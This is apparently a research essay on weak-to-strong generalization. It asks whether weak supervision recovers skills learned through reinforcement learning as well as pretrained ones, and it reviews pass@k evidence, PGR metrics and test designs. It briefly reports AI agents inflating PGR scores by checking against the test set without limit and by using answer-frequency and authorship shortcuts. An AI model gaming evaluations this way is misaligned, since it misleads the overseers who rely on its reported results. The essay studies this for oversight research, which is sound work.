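# Weak-to-Strong Recovery on Skills Acquired through Reinforcement Learning Rather Than Pretraining

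## Weak supervision, two stages of training, and the disagreement

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns from the answers of a less capable one and becomes better at the task than the model that supplied them. Researchers study it as a small-scale version of the problem people will face when they have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Most published results concern models fresh from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of mostly human-written text. Developers now add much of a model's problem-solving ability in a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), where the model practises on problems and receives a reward for reaching the right result. Researchers do not yet know whether weak supervision works as well on skills learned through RL, and the answer affects how reassuring the existing results are.

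Developers usually steer language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which depends on people rating the models' answers. In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out that if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, no rater can reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so the ratings will be partly wrong. No broadly superhuman language model existed in 2023 to test the effect of such ratings, so the team studied an analogy in which a small model took the human's place.

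### The experiment and its measure

A small pretrained model first trains on correct labels for some task. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels new examples and gets many of them wrong because it is small. A much larger pretrained model, the strong student, trains on these weak labels. A second copy of the larger model trains on correct labels instead, and its score is the strong ceiling. Burns and colleagues intend the ceiling to represent "everything the strong model knows" about the task. The experimenters score all three models on a separate test set with correct answers, which the supervisors of a superhuman model would not have.

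The performance gap recovered (PGR) puts the three scores together:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 50% of test questions correctly, the strong ceiling is 80%, and the student trained on weak labels gets 68%. The student has recovered 18 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 18/30, or 0.60. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 50% and have a PGR of 0, while one that reached 80% would have a PGR of 1.

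It is a little odd that the PGR is ever above 0, since training pushes the student to reproduce its labels, and some of them are wrong. A forum essay that shares the paper's title, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader knows the language, and the typos fit no pattern the reader would seriously consider, so the reader learns roughly what the book should have said. The comparison also suggests a limit, because a strong enough student with enough labels could learn the pattern in the errors too.

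The best-known figures date from 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. Burns and colleagues used GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2. They typically recovered about half the gap on language benchmarks, and nearly 80% after adding a training term that rewards the student for keeping to its own confident answers. Plain training on weak labels recovered only about 10% on reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Results on chess puzzles were mixed.

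Later work has confirmed the basic effect and reported higher PGRs. The research group EleutherAI used a Qwen1.5 supervisor with half a billion parameters and a Llama 3 student with 8 billion, and found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets that had any gap left to recover. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset, reaching a best PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents could check their scores against the test set without limit, so part of the 0.97 probably comes from picking what happened to do well on that set. Results on other data are a better guide, and these were mixed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical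 solutions and 0.47 on judging code, but a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems brought no statistically significant gain.

In all of these PGR experiments, the student started as a base model, one that had been pretrained but not trained further, so anything the weak labels brought out had been learned in pretraining.

### What each stage of training rewards

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its score depends only on how much probability it gave to the actual next token, whether the text is a correct proof or a confident mistake. The model improves by learning grammar, facts, writing styles and, where the text contains them, ways of solving problems. It also sees a wide range of performance, since the same forum will contain a beginner's wrong answer and an expert's correction. A pretrained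 skill is one that the base model already shows at a measurable rate.

Training on human text does not strictly limit a model to human-level ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone copying out the last line of a long calculation already has the answer, while a model predicting that line has to work it out. Still, the examples a base model learns from overwhelmingly show human-level performance.

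Outcome-based RL rewards something else. The model generates its own attempts at a problem, a checker looks at the final result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives an unusually clean case. The Chinese company took its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and went straight to RL, skipping the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked examples. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was correct (or, for programming problems, if the code passed its tests), with a further reward for laying out the response in the required format. The method then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

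$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Here *r* is the reward for an attempt, and *A*, the "advantage", sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, then, ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

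The reward depends on whether the final answer is right, so reasoning that no mathematician would write can earn full reward, while a conventional argument with a mistake at the end earns none. Over thousands of updates, the model can therefore move gradually from things the base model did occasionally to things that nobody has displayed in writing. DeepSeek-AI skipped the worked examples partly for this reason, arguing that imitating human reasoning caps a model's performance at the level of the examples and keeps it from finding "non-human-like reasoning pathways".

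By the same arithmetic, RL can only strengthen attempts that the model already produces occasionally, so it is hard to say whether RL has created a skill or made a rare one common. For this comparison, an RL-acquired skill is one that appears after outcome-based RL and that the base model shows rarely or never within a stated number of samples. Researchers usually check this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

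R1-Zero shows that RL without human demonstrations can greatly improve performance, but not that the improvement lies outside what pretraining displayed. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a single attempt. During RL, DeepSeek-AI reports, the model began to write longer responses, check its work, try other approaches and suddenly use the word "wait" more often. People do all of this too, and sometimes write it down. The model's mixing of English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning is perhaps better evidence that the reward took no account of how a person would write.

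Some researchers expect the balance to shift further towards RL. In *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, Crouse (2025) reports that David Silver and Richard Sutton believe that the knowledge available from human data is close to its limit in mathematics, coding and science, and that learning from experience is the way to superhuman ability.

Models have begun to go beyond the existing written record. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open statement about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found in it "a completely new bizarre code" and a recursive construction that struck her as alien. No human text contained that construction. It doesn't follow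 that RL produced the ability to find it, since a proof doesn't show which stage of training made it possible, and pretraining or a long search at the time of use may have contributed as much.

### Two readings of the same results

Burns and colleagues expected weak supervision to work because a strong pretrained model should already have good internal representations of the tasks that matter. If it can write complicated code, it should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak supervisor then doesn't need to teach the model anything new, and its labels only have to elicit "what the strong model already knows". If elicitation fully explains recovery, as the optimistic reading holds, weak labels need only indicate roughly which of the model's abilities the task calls for, and recovery should carry over to superhuman models, which will have more ability to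 draw on.

There is good support for this when the skill comes from pretraining. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues used no outside labels. Their algorithm searches for logically consistent labels that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. With Llama 3 models, it matched training on the datasets' own labels on three benchmarks, which cover common misconceptions, checking mathematical solutions, and helpfulness. If a model can do that well with no supervisor, a poor supervisor may not be much of a handicap. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove a version of the idea for small two-layer networks. They show that a strong model trained on a specialised weak model's output learns the task by drawing on its pretrained knowledge and keeps its other abilities. The proof assumes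 that pretraining has already organised the relevant knowledge inside the model, which would be in doubt for a skill acquired another way.

Even for pretrained skills, the usual benchmarks may overstate how well the methods work. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques that use no labels, or labels only on easier tasks, on datasets with difficulties that the usual ones lack. When the task was to sort political statements by factual correctness, most methods picked up political leaning instead, because that distinction was more prominent inside the model. No technique did reliably well. Similarly, the algorithm developed by Wen, Ankner and colleagues cannot elicit a skill or preference that is not "salient" to the pretrained model.

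The 2023 paper itself warned about this problem, which it called pretraining leakage. Recovery may look easy today because the pretraining text already showed the model human-level performance. For example, GPT-4's training data very probably included simple science questions much like those in one of the benchmarks. A superhuman model may never have seen superhuman performance in its pretraining data. Burns and colleagues wrote that its best abilities may be mostly "latent", learned through self-supervised learning or reinforcement learning rather than imitation, and that such abilities may be harder to elicit. They called this an intuition and, apart from a small experiment with image models, left it for others to test.

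Pessimists take the warning as the main point. They argue that recovery today depends on skills displayed in human text, so current results overstate what weak labels will recover from superhuman models. The forum essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* states this view most clearly. If weak labels work by tuning the student towards the closest thing it saw in pretraining, then the student can do roughly as well as the best work in the pretraining data, which in many fields means the best human work. Recovery should also fail on cases unlike anything in that data. The essay allows that neural networks have tendencies of their own, apart from what they learned from human text, and that these might carry a student somewhat further. But then the method would be working for a different reason from the one people usually give. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao,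 Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the pessimists some support by finding that weak-to-strong generalization emerges only as pretraining progresses, though one would expect a student to need some prior learning anyway.

An optimist can answer that the argument about code made no assumption about where the coding ability came from. A model that learned to program through RL can still program, and learning to check its own programs may have made it better at judging others. This seems to me the strongest objection to the pessimistic reading, but the step from writing programs to judging them needs more support.

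During pretraining, a model sees good and bad answers side by side, often with a reader's judgment attached, so it learns a distinction that weak labels can later pick out. In outcome-based RL, it sees only its own attempts and a score. The score may be enough for the model to learn the same kind of distinction, or it may leave only a way of acting that training on weak labels partly overwrites. The two readings disagree about which of these happens, and argument alone won't settle it.

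The proposed test compares PGR on pretrained and RL-acquired skills, using a model that has gone through outcome-based RL and whose base model is also available. Researchers would sort tasks by which kind of skill they draw on, then train the student on weak labels for both kinds, with supervisors that fall equally far below the strong ceiling. If the tasks are otherwise alike, a clearly lower PGR on the RL-acquired skills would favour the pessimistic reading, and similar values would favour the optimistic one. No published study appears to have run this comparison directly, so the existing evidence comes from experiments that each cover part of it.

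## How to tell which skills reinforcement learning added

Sorting tasks by whether they rely on skills from pretraining or from RL is hard, because a pretrained model that fails a problem on its first attempt may solve it on its two-hundredth. If researchers put many such problems in the RL-acquired set, they will be comparing pretrained skills with other pretrained skills, and the similar PGRs they find will look like support for the optimistic reading.

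### What repeated attempts can show

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then all *k* attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Whether a model appears to have a skill can depend on the number of attempts, k. If the model's success rate is 1%, someone who tests it once will almost certainly see it fail and may conclude that it lacks the skill. The chance of at least one success rises to 15% with 16 attempts, 47% with 64, and 92% with 256.

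Benchmark scores average pass@k over many problems, so a single score doesn't show how successes are distributed across them. Suppose one model solves every problem 1% of the time, and another solves one problem in a hundred every time and the rest never. Both score 1% at k = 1, but at k = 256 the first scores 92% and the second still scores 1%. Identifying which skills reinforcement learning added therefore requires counting successes separately for each problem.

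A count of zero is the hardest to interpret. The largest *p* that would still produce *k* straight failures 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^k = 0.05$, which gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

If the base model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. After 1,024 failures the limit is about 0.3%, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 failures. No number of failures lowers it to zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so "the base model can't do this" is meaningful only with a stated sampling limit.

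The limit also applies only to the settings that the experimenters used. Many of these studies sample each token only from the most likely options that together make up 95% of the probability, so a solution that needs a less likely token will never appear, however often the model tries. Scores also depend on formatting. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that their base model scored higher on every benchmark once they accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in the response. (RLVR, RL with verifiable rewards, is another name for outcome-based RL.) They attribute part of the early gain from RL to the model learning to present answers in the expected form, which may help explain why training with noisy rewards can work at all. A researcher who ignored this could easily mistake better formatting for a new mathematical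 skill.

### Amplified, composed and unexplained gains

RL can amplify a solution, so that the model often produces what it used to produce occasionally. It can also lead the model to combine steps it already knew separately into a procedure it did not carry out before. Sometimes the trained model succeeds where nobody has seen the base model succeed, and no known set of steps accounts for the success. It is better to call these gains "unexplained" than "new", since someone may later identify the steps or find that the base model succeeds when sampled more.

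In the comparison, amplified skills count as pretrained, while composed and unexplained skills count as RL-acquired. With enough samples, pass@k can identify the amplified skills, but it can't separate composed skills from unexplained ones because the base model scores zero on both. Researchers can separate those two only if they know which steps the base model had learned.

### The case that RL mostly amplifies

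Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for amplification in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In their maths experiments, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions that other researchers had trained with RL. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at *k* = 128. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the RL-trained models' reasoning.

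Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, defined as those the base model solved in more than 0% but less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 24 of the 25 such problems had at least one correct answer backed by sound reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, 5 of 6 did, excluding one unclear case. Most of the base model's rare successes therefore seem to be real, though six problems is a small sample.

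Wu and colleagues sampled more heavily, making up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. For each question, they recorded whether any attempt succeeded before RL, after it, both or neither. Much of their work concerns ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with an unusually long run of RL. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the model it started from. Both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so RL had amplified a skill the starting model already had.

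Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL still solved 2,388 of those its starting model had solved, lost the other 175, and gained 48 that the starting model had never solved. Those 48 are about 6% of the questions the starting model had never solved, and 39 of them are outside maths. Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in every model for which they reported totals, which is why their title refers to a "leash".

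ProRL's counts do not separate skills by origin, because its starting model was a small Qwen model that had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with RL. Anything the small model picked up from R1 counts here as a skill it had before RL, so the 48 may understate how far ProRL is from its original base model. The same team ran a cleaner comparison, using a Qwen maths base model and one dataset for two kinds of training. At k = 256, the model trained with RL gained the ability to solve 12 Minerva questions and lost it on 34, while the model trained to imitate worked solutions gained 28 and lost 18. On a single attempt, the RL model scored 41% and the imitation model 36%.

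### Does a falling pass@k show that RL adds nothing?

A benchmark's pass@k reflects the net of gains and losses, so a model that learns to solve ten new problems but can no longer solve forty others will score lower. The crossing curves therefore don't prove that RL adds no new skills, though some critics draw that conclusion from them.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call overtraining. During RL, their model made eight attempts at each training problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already within about one part in 10¹⁵ of 1. Further training on that problem can still make the model more reliable on a single attempt, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256, and it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. Most RL updates go to such problems. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data,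 the model's average single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

To see the gains and losses separately, they followed 976 held-out maths problems. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of them. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of these at least once in 256 attempts. After twenty passes it solved only 38, and it had lost 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, so the overall score fell.

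The model solved some of those 70 problems by luck. Suppose its success rate on a problem has not changed, and two batches of 256 attempts produce *c* successes in total. Each success is equally likely to fall in either batch, so all of them fall in the second with probability roughly $(1/2)^c$. That is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 70 problems, 43 had one successful attempt and only 3 had five or more.

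Chen and colleagues also cite 68 problems that the model solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, but chance could account for some of them. If the success rate on a problem stays at 0.3%, a batch of 256 attempts has a 46% chance of containing no success. The base model could therefore easily fail to solve the problem in its one batch, and two consecutive later checkpoints could easily solve it. A second batch from the base model would show how many problems appear newly solved by chance.

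They also trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which raised pass@256 above the base model's score on the two hard benchmarks. So RL need not shrink the range of problems a model can solve. However, when every attempt fails, the training can only push the model away from what it just tried, which could make it try a wider variety of approaches without teaching it any particular solution.

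The overtraining reply answers the objection, because the total can fall even when there are real gains. But it is much weaker evidence that the gains are large. Across all six checkpoints, only 11 of the 265 problems ever reached five correct answers. On ordinary maths benchmarks, with a model of this size and a fairly short RL run, most of the improvement looks like amplification.

### Composed skills in controlled experiments

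Maths benchmarks are poorly suited to identifying composed skills, because nobody knows exactly what the base model's pretraining data contained. Two groups of researchers avoided this problem by inventing tasks.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the order. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so a model could not guess what a function did from its name. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to apply each function on its own by imitating correct examples. Then they trained it with RL on problems that chained two functions, rewarding only a correct final string. They tested the model on chains of functions that had not appeared in the RL problems.

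Accuracy on chains of three functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although RL had never included chains that long. A control model that received RL only on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them. If chaining were no harder than doing three steps in a row, it should have scored about 0.9³, or 73%, on chains of three. It scored close to zero, a clear sign that it could apply the individual functions but lacked the skill to compose them.

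The type of training also mattered. Yuan and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same two-function problems with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model samples attempts and then learns to imitate the correct ones. This copy never scored above 2.6% on chains of three functions. Models without RL on chains mostly failed by ignoring all but one function or misreading the nesting, while the RL-trained model mostly failed by making a mistake in one step of a chain it had otherwise followed.

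They also repeated the pass@k comparison at each level of difficulty. On easy chains, the gap between the RL-trained model and its starting point closed as *k* rose, as Yue and colleagues had found. On chains of five, the gap widened from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 points at roughly a thousand attempts. In a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems, the closing gap on easy problems could hide the widening gap on hard ones.

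A 5% success rate on chains of three is still too high to call the skill absent before RL, so the longer chains are better candidates for an RL-acquired skill. Some of the successes may be false, because some of the functions leave many strings unchanged. For example, one function removes everything that isn't a letter, so a model that ignored it would still give the right answer for a string made only of letters.

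Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained a small model from scratch only on single rewriting steps in an invented grammar, such as replacing "dff" with "b". In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens, and the reward depended on the last symbol and on whether the steps were in the right format. The harder problems needed more single steps than would fit in that limit.

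On the two hardest levels, the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems. Those 16,384 failures per level put its average success rate on those problems below about 0.02%. After RL, the model solved some of them within 16 attempts. The experimenters knew every rule, so they could check how the model reached its solutions. It had learned valid shortcuts that combined several steps into one. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can go straight to "a". The shortcuts became common only after thousands of rounds of RL, and the model reused them across problems.

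The token limit explains much of the base model's score of zero. Even if it made no mistakes, the base model would run out of tokens on these problems, and with a higher limit it might solve some of them by the longer procedure. RL added the shorter procedure, which is a real skill but a narrower one than "solving problems the base model can't solve" suggests. The skill also depended on pretraining. The shortcuts barely developed when the pretraining data contained as many reducing steps but fewer of them in a row.

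Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a much larger model pretrained on ordinary text, to simplify logical circuits. They disguised the names of the logic gates and fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the token limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four levels of increasing difficulty, with only 16 attempts each, and every step in those solutions was valid. It also used a shortcut that neither training stage had required, correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, but it never found a second, structurally different shortcut in the 11 circuits where that shortcut would have worked.

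Other experiments show that RL on separate skills does not automatically teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of maths problems, models often exceeded 69% on each of two skills after RL on the separate skills, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on composed tasks helped the separate skills much more than RL on the separate skills helped composed tasks. Both results agree with that of the control model trained only on single functions. RL seems to teach composition when the training problems require it and the model already has the separate skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), which supports the second condition, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that first learned the separate skills reached 37% on unfamiliar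 combinations after RL, while one that first imitated solutions to combined problems reached 17%.

*Select and Improve* (2026) acknowledges that one of its results is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The model knew the separate steps and practised on chains of three to five sub-problems, but RL brought no improvement unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. A likely reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues began RL with chains of two, which their model sometimes got right. A model that starts with chains of three to five may never succeed, and so get no reward to learn from. If so, RL-acquired skills will tend to lie just beyond what the model could already do.

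### Zero success before RL in a maze task

The strongest claim that RL added a skill the starting model lacked comes from an experiment with mazes. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) showed pictures of small mazes to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an image-and-text model, and asked for the moves from start to goal. Before RL, the model solved no five-move mazes in up to 512 attempts each, or in 1,024 attempts in an extended test. After RL, it solved 7.6% of them on a single attempt and all of them within 128 attempts. It also solved some mazes of six and seven moves, which were longer than any in its training.

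However, Shen and colleagues also gave partial credit for each correct move at the start of the path, because they worried that a model with no successes would have nothing to learn from. This guides the model towards the solution one move at a time, which is closer to supervised teaching than a right-or-wrong reward is.

The zero is also lower than random guessing would give. With four possible moves, a random sequence of five has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the right path, so 1,024 random attempts per maze would solve about 63% of the mazes. On two-move mazes, the model before RL scored 1.1%, while random guessing would score about 6%. The model seems to have been stuck in some wrong way of answering, in which case more samples reveal little about what it could do. The maze skill may well have been absent, but a fixed habit of answering badly would also keep the score at zero as the number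 of attempts grew.

None of these experiments clearly shows an outcome-based reward producing a skill with no known components. The 48 questions that ProRL gained and the newly solved maths problems are still unexplained because nobody has tested whether the earlier model knew the steps.

### A rule for sorting skills

A workable rule starts with a true base model and a version of it that has been through outcome-based RL, with no training on another model's solutions in between. Both get the same prompt with a few worked examples, the same generous token limit, and a marking scheme that accepts a correct answer wherever it appears. For each problem, researchers draw 1,024 attempts from the base model and 256 from the RL-trained one, and then sort as follows:

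- The skill is pretrained if the base model succeeds at least 5 times, whether or not RL makes it more frequent.
- The skill is RL-acquired if the base model never succeeds and the RL-trained model succeeds at least 13 times, or about 5%.
- Everything else stays out of the two sets, though it remains useful to anyone who treats the base model's success rate as a continuous variable.

The 5% requirement guards against chance successes and ensures that the strong ceiling leaves a gap to recover. For each skill in the RL-acquired set, researchers can test the base model on the separate steps. If the model performs each step well but does far worse on the whole task than the product of its success rates on the steps would predict, the skill is composed. If it also fails on the steps, or nobody can identify them, the skill stays unexplained.

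The rule can go wrong by treating a rare pretrained skill as RL-acquired. The chance of this depends on how rare the skill is:

| Base model's true success rate | Chance of no success in 256 attempts | Chance of no success in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.6% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 0.3% | 46% | 4.6% |
| 0.1% | 77% | 36% |

With 1,024 attempts, the rule misses fewer than 5% of skills that the base model shows at a rate of 0.3% or more. The share of mistakes in the final RL-acquired set could be higher if many problems are borderline, as seems to be the case in maths benchmarks. Of the 152 problems that Chen and colleagues' model lost, 61 had just one correct base answer in 256. A second batch of 1,024 attempts, drawn only for problems that have passed the rule, would cut the error to about 0.2% for skills shown at a rate of 0.3%, and to about 13% for those shown at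 0.1%.

The opposite mistake is to call an RL-acquired skill pretrained because the base model guessed correctly. If a guess is right one time in 1,000, the base model will reach five lucky successes on only about 0.4% of such problems. If a guess is right one time in 200, it will do so on over half, so multiple-choice questions are useless here unless someone checks the working. Even at one in 1,000, about 64% of RL-acquired problems will show at least one lucky success and drop out of both sets. Reading the few correct answers and discarding those with unsound reasoning would return many of these problems to the RL-acquired set. Yue and colleagues' check gives a rough idea of how often this matters. They found no sound solution for 1 in 25 of the hardest solved problems on GSM8K and 1 in 6 on AIME.

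The rule excludes most existing material. Of the 265 maths problems that Chen and colleagues followed, at most three could have passed after two rounds of training, and at most one after twenty. That is too few for a PGR comparison. Researchers will need much longer RL runs or tasks built for the purpose. The logical circuits come closest so far, because the reward depends only on the final answer and a program can check every step. But the model learned the single steps through fine-tuning just before RL, which only approximates learning them from ordinary text.

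## How to measure and compare the recovered share

An experimenter can test weak supervision on skills that RL added either by giving weak labels to a model that has already been through RL or by using weak supervision in place of the RL. Both experiments produce a PGR, but the two PGRs measure different things.

### The elicitation test and the replacement test

In an elicitation test, the student is a model that has already learned the skill through RL. The weak supervisor labels examples of a task that uses the skill, and the student trains on those labels. A second copy of the RL-trained model trains on correct labels, and its performance is the strong ceiling.

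In a replacement test, the student is the base model, which has not yet learned the skill. The weak supervisor replaces the true reward, either by scoring the student's attempts or by writing solutions for it to imitate. The ceiling is the score the same base model reaches after RL with the true reward.

| | Elicitation test | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|
| Student | RL-trained model | Base model |
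| The weak supervisor supplies | Labels for a task that uses the skill | Rewards or worked solutions |
| Strong ceiling | RL-trained model after training on correct labels | Base model after RL with true rewards |
| Question | Do weak labels bring out a skill the student holds? | Can weak supervision build the skill? |

Optimists and pessimists disagree about skills that a model already has, so only the elicitation test addresses that dispute directly. Some of the most relevant published experiments are closer to replacement tests. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model learns maths from a weaker model's solutions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) covers RL with noisy rewards, scarce data, or a majority vote in place of the correct answer.

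A replacement test can give a poor result simply because the base model rarely succeeds, which makes most of the rewarded attempts wrong. Suppose a weak grader accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If the base model succeeds 30% of the time, about 79% of the rewarded attempts are correct. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% are correct, and training mostly reinforces mistakes. Recovery could therefore collapse on RL-acquired skills even if those skills are not hard to elicit.

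### Finding something for weak labels to bring out

In the elicitation test, a high PGR can hide damage to a skill learned through RL. RL trains a model to use the skill whenever it meets a suitable problem, so the student will usually show the skill when simply asked. Training on weak answers to the same problems can then only preserve the skill or damage it. Suppose the student solves 78% of the problems before any weak training, the supervisor solves 30%, and the ceiling is 80%. If the student solves only 70% after weak training, the PGR is 40/50, or 0.80, which looks like excellent recovery even though the student's score fell by 8 points.

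Something similar has happened with chess, a pretrained skill. The pretraining data for the GPT-4 family included chess games, and Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors sometimes solved fewer puzzles than they had before fine-tuning.

The task therefore has to use the skill in a new way that RL did not reward. An obvious choice is to have the student judge whether a proposed solution to a problem is sound. The task would be better if it included solutions that reach the right answer through an invalid step. Otherwise, a reasoning model can often judge a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing final answers, which is close to what RL trained it to do. The rewriting tasks that Abdulsalam and colleagues designed suit this well, because the reward in those tasks did not depend on whether the steps were valid.

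A student that judges badly after weak training may never have learned anything useful for judging. Two other scores help rule this out. The first is the RL-trained model's score after training on correct labels, which shows whether it can learn the task. The second is the score of a copy that never acquired the underlying skill but received the same training. If the copy judges just as well, the labels taught the task from scratch and there was nothing to elicit. The test works only where the RL-trained model scores clearly higher than the copy. A small training set helps because it leaves less room to teach the task from scratch.

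Shortcuts can also raise scores on judging tasks. When Wen and colleagues had AI agents try to raise the PGR, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a maths problem was often correct. On code, the agents grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often right. These shortcuts need neither the weak labels nor the student's own knowledge, and such methods still scored well on test problems from other sources. One precaution is to include one sound and one unsound solution to each problem, both written by the same model.

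### What PGR leaves out

PGR takes no account of what the student could do before weak training. Write *W*, *S* and *C* for the scores of the weak supervisor, the trained student and the ceiling, and $S_0$ for the student's score before it sees any weak labels. The share of the available improvement that the labels brought about is

$$R = \frac{S - S_0}{C - S_0}$$

In the earlier example, the student scored 68%, the supervisor 50% and the ceiling 80%, giving a PGR of 0.60. If the student already scored 66% with a good prompt, the labels added 2 points out of a possible 14, and *R* is 0.14. If it already scored 72%, the labels lowered its score by 4 points, and *R* is −0.5. The PGR is the same in both cases. *R* is more informative for an elicitation test because it measures only the change due to the labels.

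*R* depends on how well the experimenter prompts the untrained student. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* reports a "notably poor" score for its 70-billion-parameter student before training, and attributes this to abilities that the model had not yet fully realised. Some of the gain over such a score may come only from learning to answer in the expected form. Wen and colleagues used a heavily optimised prompt for the same measurement, which gives a fairer starting point. Adding correct examples to the prompt can raise the untrained student's score further. Burns and colleagues found that on many language tasks, five such examples brought their largest models close to their fine-tuned scores. Training on weak labels may add little on such tasks.

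*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) introduces a different comparison, the "outperforming ratio". This ratio divides the error of a strong model trained on a small set of correct labels by the error of the student trained on weak labels, with both errors measured from the lowest error achievable. A ratio above 1 means that the student trained on weak labels has the lower error. The ratio helps someone decide which labels to collect, but it doesn't show how much of the student's skill remains hidden.

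Both PGR and *R* become erratic when the gap in the denominator is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a student at 81% has a PGR of 1.5, while a student at 77% has a PGR of −0.5. EleutherAI left out four datasets on which all three models scored above 0.999, and one of its graphs cuts off several extremely low PGRs. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the PGR as invalid wherever the weak model beats the ceiling. One of its ceilings on GSM8K is 12.6%, so the gap there can't exceed 12.6 points.

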